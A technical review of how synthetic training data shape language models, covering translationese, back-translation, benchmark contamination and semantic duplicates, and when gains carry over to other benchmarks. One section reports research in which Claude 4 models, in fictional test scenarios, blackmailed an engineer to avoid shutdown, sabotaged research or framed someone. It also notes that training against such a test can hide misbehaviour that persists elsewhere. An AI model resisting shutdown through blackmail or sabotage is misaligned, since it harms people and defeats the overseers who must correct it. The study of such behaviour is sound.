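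*Lost in Literalism* (2025) reports that large language models still produce translationese, although they learn mostly from untranslated text and so should be less prone to it. The paper attributes this to supervised training. In one example, a model translated "suffer" in "suffer night blindness" with a Chinese verb that speakers don't normally use for diseases. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites evidence that language models translate less literally than earlier systems, but adds that their training data probably include a lot of machine-translated web text, especially in smaller languages. A model can therefore pick up translationese before developers deliberately add synthetic pairs.

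Developers still use back-translation for languages with little parallel data. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, combines it with automatic quality estimates for each synthetic pair. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, 2026) tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,000 real pairs, 40,000 English sentences and 40,000 sentences in Odia or Swahili. The study compared results on an in-domain test and on Flores-200, a separate multilingual benchmark. The table gives the change in points on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality score, relative to training on the real pairs alone.

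| Direction | Beam search, in domain | Beam search, Flores-200 | Sampling, in domain | Sampling, Flores-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Odia | +30.6 | +13.8 | +24.3 | +8.4 |
| Odia→English | +17.8 | +11.1 | +9.7 | −2.1 |
| English→Swahili | +25.0 | +21.4 | +20.8 | +17.8 |
| Swahili→English | +8.5 | +6.5 | +2.6 | −0.8 |

The gain was larger in domain in every case, and with sampled back-translations, scores for translation into English rose in domain but fell on Flores-200. A second metric, based mainly on overlapping characters, also fell on Flores-200 for Odia to English but rose slightly for Swahili to English, so only the Odia loss is reasonably clear. The poor quality of the synthetic Odia probably caused that loss, since it disappeared when beam search produced better sentences. In systems with plenty of real data, by contrast, noisier back-translations tend to help.

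Bathla and colleagues also tried a method much like forward translation, in which the model trained on its own translations for three rounds. By the end, 99% of its translations into Odia contained no Odia script, and most were in English. They still scored between 29.6 and 42.3 on XCOMET-XXL, which doesn't check the language of the output, compared with about 20 for the model before any training.

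## Training data shaped like a benchmark

Back-translated text accidentally resembled half of a translation test set. Language model developers often want such a resemblance, because they compare their models on well-known benchmarks and benchmark tasks are usually worth doing well. Their synthetic exercises can share a benchmark's format, difficulty and content without including any of its items.

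HumanEval, for years the main test of code generation, is easy to imitate. It has 164 hand-written problems, each with the first line of a Python function, a short description and some tests. *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (Wang, He et al., 2024) lists the ways developers have produced training exercises for such tasks. Self-Instruct shows a model some seed exercises and has it write new ones, which tends to preserve the seeds' format. Evol-Instruct has the model rewrite exercises to make them more complex, so a developer can adjust the difficulty. OSS-Instruct builds exercises around snippets of real code.

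Training data can overlap with a benchmark without anyone having copied it, because elementary tasks are common. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python problems, includes the task of writing a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, contain a function that does the same thing with different code and comments.

Developers can also select data that suit a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures after testing candidates on benchmarks. A mixture chosen this way can favour the test tasks even if nobody wrote exercises for them.

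### Semantic duplicates in a training corpus

A semantic duplicate is a training item with the same content as a test item but different wording. The Olmo 3 example comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026). They count an item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, which includes harder tasks that contain the test task. They call generalization shallow when training on duplicates of some benchmark items also raises scores on the benchmark's other items, but not on related benchmarks.

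They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used an embedding model to turn each text into a vector and compared these vectors with those of the benchmark items by cosine similarity, which is higher for texts with related content. For each item and each of five training datasets, they took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1%. One language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger one checked those marked as duplicates.

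Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the search covered only part of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates. In a check against human labels, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces cases in which the training problem contained the test problem, and it wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates.

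Standard filters mainly check for shared strings of text, so they miss most of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

### What training on the duplicates did

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks (MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP) in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both halves. MuSR contains reasoning problems told as long stories. They used only its 250 murder mysteries, which a program and a language model had each built from a tree of facts. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house.

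They made semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark. For MuSR, they generated a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing facts that did not affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzle, shuffled its clues or replaced its categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they produced five paraphrases and five new solutions for each problem. As a control, they also trained on the most similar non-duplicates in Olmo's corpus.

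The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points. "Seen" items had duplicates in the fine-tuning data and "unseen" items did not. The related benchmarks were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0.0 to +1.5 |
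| MuSR | Similar items | – | −0.7 to +2.6 | −3.2 to −1.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar items | – | −14.0 | – |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| MBPP | Similar items | – | +2.4 | −2.2 |

Only MuSR clearly fits shallow generalization, with a gain of up to 22 points on unseen items and almost no change on the related benchmark, TrueDetective. Even there, the evidence against transfer is weak, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%, and the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is by far the closest match of the three related benchmarks,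 and training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised HumanEval scores more than MBPP scores.

The MBPP result may also reflect the variety of the training data. Exact duplicates mostly helped with the problems they copied and lowered the HumanEval score, while the rewritten problems and solutions helped with both halves and with HumanEval. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

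### Gains at realistic rates

A training set made up entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in practice. For an MBPP problem, about 40% of the candidates they sampled from the most similar 0.1% of the data were duplicates. That is about 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in every 10,000 training items.

They then took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. In another version, the 500 replacements were exact copies. These are the accuracies on the other 125 items after ten passes through the data:

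| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 9.9 to 11.4 points compared with ordinary data. The Olmo gain depends on when training stops. There was no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on ordinary data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Compared with the earlier 57.4%, the duplicates added 5 points.

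The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose simple tasks appear in a lot of code, but less realistic for harder benchmarks. The search found only a few duplicates for a typical CodeForces problem and none for MuSR. Also, because all 125 items had duplicates at once, MuSR stories made up 5% of the training set.

### What the control means for surface form

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from their control that similarity of topic does not explain the gains. This counts against a loose version of the surface-pattern account, in which any text that resembles a benchmark raises the score on it. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a model picks up regularities specific to the benchmark. The corpus items nearest to MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and manual review found nothing like a MuSR problem. The control items therefore lacked both MuSR's format and its content,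 so their failure doesn't show which of the two matters.

The unseen half is more informative. A retelling of one murder mystery duplicates only that mystery, though it has the same format as the others in the benchmark, with two suspects and clues about means, motive and opportunity. The retellings helped as much with the unseen mysteries as with the ones they retold, so the model must have learned something that the mysteries share.

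The model may have learned a surface pattern, such as where the stories tend to mention the decisive clue, or a sound method, such as checking each suspect for all three elements. The training items also came with step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions instead, MuSR scores were 4 to 5 points lower, so part of the gain depends on the quality of the demonstrated reasoning. A test that kept the reasoning but changed the form of the stories would help separate these explanations.

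MBPP offers a stricter control, since its nearest neighbours in the corpus are likely to include other short programming tasks. Training on these neighbours added 2.4 points, against 7.2 for semantic duplicates of other MBPP problems, but the standard errors are too large for the difference to be reliable. Wording may matter on ZebraLogic, where training on exact copies of some puzzles improved results on the others, but training on paraphrases that kept every name and value did not. However, Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, an error its developers have since fixed, so memory of the original wording may explain the difference.

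### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied benchmark-shaped training on a larger scale by comparing models that had different amounts of it. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They split the models by date at November 2023, around when developers began to report practices like adding instructions and answers to pretraining data.

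Larger training runs give higher scores, so a fair comparison has to account for computing power. They fitted this equation to each benchmark:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Below a threshold c, more computation does not raise accuracy, and above it accuracy rises at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models after allowing for computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

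They then trained every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and θ fell to nearly zero on both benchmarks. When the researchers trained only some of the older models on this data, those models gained an advantage over the rest much like that of the newer models.

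Their most direct evidence about form comes from two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The usual way to score these is to check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant advantage when scored this way. When the researchers instead listed the options for the same questions and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models had a large advantage. Their advantage on MMLU also disappeared when the options were no longer listed. Memory of particular test questions is therefore an unlikely explanation. Newer models were mostly better at answering in this format and did not necessarily know more.

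The adjustment moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings and 4.8 in the MMLU rankings, and it moved one model by 21 places. After the adjustment, the best scores available for a given amount of computation had improved since November 2023 by a sixth as much as the unadjusted scores had.

Preparation also affected emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability in larger models. Without preparation, older models stayed near chance on MMLU until their training reached about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as many. Some smaller models evidently had knowledge that they could not show in the test's format.

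These results are about training for a task in general, and synthetic data are only one way of doing it. Few developers publish their training data, so the study infers how the newer models were prepared from their scores and technical reports. Skill at multiple choice is also sometimes more than an artefact. Learning to solve arithmetic word problems is close to what GSM8K is meant to measure, so the 19 points there are harder to dismiss than the 7 points on MMLU.

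### HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench in 2024

Two comparisons from 2024 became the standard evidence that models were fitted too closely to benchmarks. In one, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) compared models' results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of new problems from programming contests, with their results on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests.

Base models and most commercial ones did about as well on HumanEval+ as on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, but many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. The instruction-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Jain and colleagues suggested that the open models' fine-tuning data were less diverse. That fits the surface-pattern account, and several of these models had been trained on synthetic exercises, but the comparison didn't test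 the explanation by varying the training data.

Wang and colleagues varied the training data and found leakage. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on several sets of coding exercises, then removed items that shared too many word sequences with HumanEval and retrained the model.

| Training data | Share removed | HumanEval, before and after | LiveCodeBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
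| Code-Feedback | 3.4% | 64.0 → 56.7 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 2.8% | 68.3 → 65.9 | 15.3 → 13.0 |

A few near-copies in Code-Feedback account for 7.3 points on HumanEval, or 12 of its 164 problems. Leakage explains less about the Magicoder data, produced with Evol-Instruct, where cleaning lowered the LiveCodeBench score about as much as the HumanEval score. The cleaned data still gave 65.9% on HumanEval, compared with 57.3% for Wang and colleagues' own best set, although their set did better on LiveCodeBench (16.8% against 13.0%). They suspect that some leaked items remained. Exercises that only shared HumanEval's form could produce the same result, and so could semantic duplicates, which this kind of cleaning tends to miss.

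### GSM8K and GSM1k in 2024

The other comparison kept the form of the test as constant as possible. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and aimed for a given number of solution steps. The researchers then selected problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K. Other annotators tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed in with four GSM8K problems and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

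Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, and nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop. The strongest models of the time showed little or none. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leakage was again part of the explanation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was weak. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model built on synthetic solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues think the reward model may have passed on information about how GSM8K problems are solved. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although they had trained on a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training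 data similar to GSM8K, or chose the version of a model that scored best on it.

*Excess Separability* (2026) lists memorisation, imperfect matching, and overfitting to GSM8K's surface conventions as the possible causes of such a gap, and points out that scores alone are not enough to distinguish them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is similarly cautious. GSM1k copies GSM8K so closely that it would also hardly reveal a model's reliance on GSM8K's usual phrasing, or the benefit of extensive practice on such problems. A drop of at most 8 points is therefore compatible with the 19-point advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute to such practice.

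### Where these comparisons stand now

Both comparisons are now out of date. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in June 2024, which leaves little room for a gap. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rates LiveCodeBench as highly saturated, meaning it no longer separates the top models well.

LiveCodeBench has also lost the protection of new problems. Its latest release ends in April 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), so none of its problems are new to models trained on later data. The review treats HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench as useful only for continuity with earlier work. It also reports that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. OpenAI called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and found that many of its tests reject correct solutions.

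Later analyses have made the older results on LiveCodeBench harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues had found that some models did much worse on contest problems published after the models' training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) repeated the comparison for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using problems that another model had reworded without changing their solutions, and found no clear decline. The models may have remembered the original wording, or the rewording may have changed how hard the problems were. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found no clear break at the training cutoff of a newer model, DeepSeek-V3-0324.

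### A benchmark-like format that brought little

Imitating a benchmark's format does not guarantee a higher score. *FineInstructions* compares several ways of turning web documents into training data. Its own templates come from real users' questions. Instruction Pre-Training (IPT) uses a model trained on academic question-answering datasets to add questions and answers to each document. Nemotron-CC mixes rephrased documents, questions and lists of facts, and its question-and-answer portion also served as a separate training set.

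The researchers trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on the same amount of text, and tested them on MixEval, a selection of questions from academic benchmarks such as MMLU and TriviaQA.

| Source documents | Training data | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPT | Original documents | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| IPT | IPT questions and answers | 19.8 | 16.7 |
| IPT | FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 |
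| Nemotron-CC | Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-CC | Full Nemotron-CC mixture | 24.5 | 16.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | Nemotron-CC questions and answers only | 27.1 | 18.9 |
| Nemotron-CC | FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 |

IPT and the Nemotron-CC mixture contain multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions much like those in the benchmarks, but they added only 2.0 and 0.5 points on the main test, while FineInstructions added 13.9 and 9.0. On AlpacaEval, which uses more realistic requests, a judge model preferred the FineInstructions model's answers to the IPT model's 68.2% of the time and to the Nemotron-CC model's 65.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of their templates.

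This is good evidence that a familiar layout alone adds little, but the experiment doesn't cleanly compare benchmark-like data with varied data. Many of the rival questions, such as "What club does Helen like?", make sense only beside their source document. Many MixEval questions stand alone, as do all the FineInstructions examples, about half of which use templates from search-engine questions. FineInstructions may therefore resemble MixEval more closely in that respect than the data that imitated academic benchmarks. The experiment also varied the templates, answers and filtering together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from variety.

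### An alignment test

The same problem arises when the benchmark measures behaviour instead of ability. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude 4 models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Some models, for example, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across scenarios that offered a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

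The researchers first trained models on scenarios structured like the test's. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios and kept only responses in which the AI resisted the temptation in the scenario. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test, so leakage into the pretraining data cannot explain the results.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the test |
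|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar scenarios with good behaviour, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same approach, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios like the test.

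The advice data worked as well on the test with about 1/28 as much text, and the model trained on it also did better on the audit. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so the data look quite different from the test. Fictional stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, look even less like the test. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

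The two kinds of data differed in how their answers were made as well as in shape. Claude revised every answer in the advice data to fit the constitution, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Answer quality therefore mattered a great deal, and a comparison that gave both kinds of data the same revision would show more clearly what the change of scenario contributed. Kutasov and colleagues also worked with one company's models and a limited set of audits. Their practical objection to training against the test holds regardless, because such training makes the test less able to reveal misbehaviour that may persist elsewhere.

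## When gains from synthetic data carry over

Synthetic data do not always weaken transfer. Zhang and Pavlick looked for this effect in ordinary synthetic pairs and mostly did not find it, though the retold MuSR murder mysteries also brought almost no gain on a related benchmark. In four other experiments, models trained on synthetic data improved on corpora that the data did not imitate, sometimes more than on the imitated corpus.

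### Puzzles and fictional worlds

A multi-hop question requires facts from more than one document. For instance, one might have to identify the district that a Japanese electronics chain is named after, then find which towns merged to form it. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer such questions without using any real multi-hop questions, in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

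One of their four datasets, PhantomWiki, has invented communities of 25 people, an article about each person, and template questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The other three contain arithmetic word problems (GSM-Infinite), questions about family trees, and puzzles about who is lying. Programs generated all four datasets, so every question has a known answer. The researchers trained four models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions from one dataset at a time. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

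The models then answered 500 questions from each of five multi-hop benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia or its database, Wikidata. Their F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, rose on all five. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved by 56% to 131% after training on PhantomWiki. These increases are relative to low starting scores, such as 36 out of 100 on HotpotQA and 14 on MuSiQue.

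Some of the improvement could have come from the models learning to put the answer between the tags that the scoring program reads. To test this, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for using the tags, whether or not the answer was correct. The table shows F1 before and after this format-only training, with standard errors of 1 to 2 points.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
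|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 → 38 | 37 → 34 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 → 64 | 64 → 67 | 34 → 35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 48 → 47 | 66 → 48 | 27 → 26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 → 43 | 14 → 30 | 4 → 20 |

Formatting explains a large part of the gain for Qwen2.5, which hardly ever used the tags correctly at first. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the other three models' gains must come entirely from better reasoning. That is convincing for Qwen3-0.6B but less so for Qwen3-1.7B, which gained about 5 points on HotpotQA from format training and 7 from training on the arithmetic problems. Better evidence that Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning improved would be useful. There is some such evidence for the smallest model, whose written reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers to real questions as training went on.

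PhantomWiki's question templates are as rigid as any described in earlier sections, but the model still has to read the articles to find the answers. Each community has different people and relationships, so the same form of question has a different answer each time. With SyntaxSQLNet's templates, by contrast, a model could always get the right column by copying its name from the question.

None of the four datasets imitates a real multi-hop corpus, so the experiment doesn't show that imitating one is harmless. Training on real questions still gave larger gains, especially on the benchmark the questions came from. Results were also less consistent for two larger models (4 and 7 billion parameters), although the researchers had to use weaker training settings for these because of memory limits.

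### Rewarding answers and imitating solutions

GSM-Infinite includes written solutions, so Kabra and colleagues could compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the solutions word by word.

| Model and test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM-Infinite accuracy | 2.4 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA F1 | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
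| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM-Infinite accuracy | 13.5 | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA F1 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

With supervised training, the smaller model gained 75 points on new synthetic problems but only about 4 on HotpotQA. With reinforcement learning, it gained less on the synthetic problems but nearly three times as much on HotpotQA.

The answers were correct in both cases, so label quality does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the solutions all follow one rigid pattern, defining each quantity as a letter and then computing it. Supervised training teaches the model to write that way, whereas with reinforcement learning the model writes its own solution and only the final answer affects the reward.

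*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varying the wording of prompts helps supervised training. In its decision-making tasks, models trained with one fixed prompt relied on that prompt's wording, and training with varied prompts removed this dependence. When worked reasoning was also added, supervised training matched or exceeded reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the two methods might otherwise differ. In a simplified model, both learn the problems that the training data cover, but reinforcement learning spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers, which helps on new problems.

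### Synthetic questions from one corpus

Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the four-cell comparison in *S³-R1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search for documents and answer multi-hop questions, and all its real training questions came from MuSiQue. To make more questions, they picked the 10,000 the model handled worst and gave the source documents for those questions to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt included other hard MuSiQue questions as examples but asked for a question different from the original, and a filter removed close copies.

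Gemini then answered each new question twice, once from the correct documents and once from 40 search results. The pipeline kept the question only if the two answers largely agreed. The table compares training with and without these questions. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference, and the last column is the share of necessary documents the model found.

| Test set | Exact match | Gain | Documents found |
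|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 31.7 → 34.5 | +2.8 | 60.5 → 61.9 |
| HotpotQA | 44.1 → 48.3 | +4.2 | 72.1 → 78.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 47.5 → 51.9 | +4.4 | 77.7 → 83.8 |
| CofCA | 35.8 → 45.5 | +9.7 | 46.4 → 49.7 |

The gain was larger on every outside corpus than on MuSiQue, the opposite of what a copied shortcut would produce. Gemini had to answer in at most five words, so the model might have improved its exact-match score just by learning to give short answers. But shorter answers would not help it find more of the right documents.

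However, the outside corpora are fairly similar to the in-domain one. All four test sets rely on Wikipedia, and CofCA, where the gain was largest, consists of questions rewritten from the other three, including MuSiQue.

The extra questions mostly helped with long chains of reasoning. When Goel and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right, the score on two-step MuSiQue questions fell from 53.8% to 52.6%, while the score on three-step questions rose from 36.1% to 40.9%. On CofCA, the score rose by 4.5 points on two-step questions and 10.9 points on four-step questions. This makes sense, because the pipeline started from questions the model found hard.

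### A gain that shrinks with distance

*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how far such gains carry over, using a method for models that answer questions about images. The model, BAGEL-7B, receives a benchmark's questions without the answers and generates similar ones. It picks the answer first and then generates an image to fit, so it can produce a valid exercise even when it can't solve the original. It checks each image against the intended description, discards exercises that are too easy or too hard for it, and trains on the rest.

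These data imitate the evaluation questions as directly as possible without access to the answers. Kaya and colleagues tested the trained models on other benchmarks in 50 combinations, half within one domain (such as questions about photographs) and half across domains.

| Where the model was tested | Average relative gain |
|---|---|
| The benchmark that the data imitate | 6.4% |
| Another benchmark in the same domain | 4.3% |
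| A benchmark in a different domain | 0.5% |

The last two averages use the same 14 source benchmarks and the same trained models, so differences in the quality of the synthetic data can't explain the drop between them. Differences between the target benchmarks might explain part of the drop. The first average covers all 17 benchmarks and depends heavily on OK-VQA, where the score rose by 44%. Without OK-VQA, the average would be about 4%. Still, data made for the target benchmark did better than data made for another benchmark in most individual combinations.

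Some combinations lowered scores even though the averages are positive, so a developer can't infer from the 0.5% average that data for one task won't hurt performance on another. Data imitating VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photographs, lowered the score on the Chinese version of MM-Bench, a multiple-choice test, by 10.4%. Scores on OK-VQA rose with every source tried, by 9.6% to 36.0%. Data imitating the English version of MM-Bench helped on the Chinese version as much as data imitating the Chinese version did, and vice versa.

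Other results suggest that transfer depends more on whether the training and test tasks require the same skills than on whether they look alike. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) describes an image generator trained only on coloured shapes. Across 160 ordinary prompts, human raters preferred its pictures over the original model's in 71.6% of comparisons. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, it also outscored a model trained on prompts about real objects. Its advantage came mainly from placing and counting objects, which the training on shapes had exercised. The two models were about equal at drawing single objects.

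### News translations in 2023

An older translation study found gains that hardly shrank at all. For *Leveraging Synthetic Targets for Machine Translation*, Mittal, Hrinchuk and Kuchaiev (2023) trained English-to-German systems on 57 million sentence pairs from the WMT news translation competition. In one version they kept the human translations, and in the other they replaced every one with the output of a strong existing system, the teacher. These are the gains in BLEU from the replacement:

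| Size of the new system | WMT | TED talks | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +2.1 | +2.5 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Medium | +1.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| As large as the teacher | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.7 |

This resembles forward translation, which did badly in Bogoychev and Sennrich's experiments, but here the teacher had trained on far more data than the new system. Some of what the new system learned from the teacher may have come from outside the news, so the result is weaker evidence that news data alone transfer. In a parallel English-to-Russian experiment, the teacher had trained on the same 25 million pairs, and the gain was 0.8 points for the small system and zero for one as large as the teacher.

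Mittal and colleagues also found a limit when they adapted finished systems to TED talks. Training on translations by a teacher that had not been adapted to talks gave scores up to 1.3 points lower than training on human translations. When the teacher had been adapted, its translations gave higher scores than human ones. All of these results are in BLEU, which is a weakness because BLEU and human raters had disagreed about forward translation before.

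### Four conditions compared

These gains might have carried over because the synthetic examples varied in surface form while teaching the same skill, the answers were checked, the base model had already learned enough, and the outside corpus was similar to the original one.

| | Surface | Check on answers | Base model | Outside corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | Fixed templates, changing facts | A program knows the answer | Pretrained | New wording, related reasoning |
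| Goel and colleagues | New questions unlike the originals | Two answers must agree | Pretrained, also trained on real MuSiQue | Other questions about Wikipedia |
| Kaya and colleagues | New questions and images | The model checks its own images | Pretrained, also the generator | Both near and far |
| Mittal and colleagues | Real English, one system's German | None, but a stronger teacher | Trained from scratch | Talks, medicine and law |

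Gains carried over in the first study despite its fixed templates, and in the last without any check, so neither varied wording nor checking is necessary. The four studies differ in too many ways to show more than that. Some other experiments have changed one condition at a time.

The most controlled evidence concerns the base model's knowledge. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of every difficulty in one setting, but only the simplest problems in a second. They varied how common the second setting was, then applied reinforcement learning to both settings.

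When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining data or less, the models did not learn to solve its harder problems. At 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations. A little prior knowledge can therefore determine whether a skill extends to a new surface, although this is not transfer in the strict sense because the reinforcement learning included the second setting.

Too much prior knowledge also leaves little to gain. In another of their experiments, reinforcement learning did not increase the share of familiar problems that the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Practice on slightly harder problems did increase that share for problems beyond the pretraining range. Less prior knowledge may be why Kabra and colleagues' smallest models improved most, though the weaker settings for the larger ones could also explain it.

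The evidence on surface variation from varied prompts is fairly direct, but it comes from decision-making tasks with changed instructions, not from independent corpora. Kaya and colleagues tested variation only on the benchmark that the exercises imitated. Without the instruction to write diverse exercises, a larger share of the exercises was correct (85.6% against 81.8%), but the average gain fell from 4.35% to 3.47%.

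Variation helps only if the text also contains something to learn, since random text is varied too. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) estimate a dataset's learnable structure from how far and how long a model's loss falls. Repetitive text and noise both score close to zero. When they rewarded a generator for raising this score, its data led to better results on a set of language-understanding tasks than data from the same generator without the reward. They did not separately test which features of the text caused the improvement.

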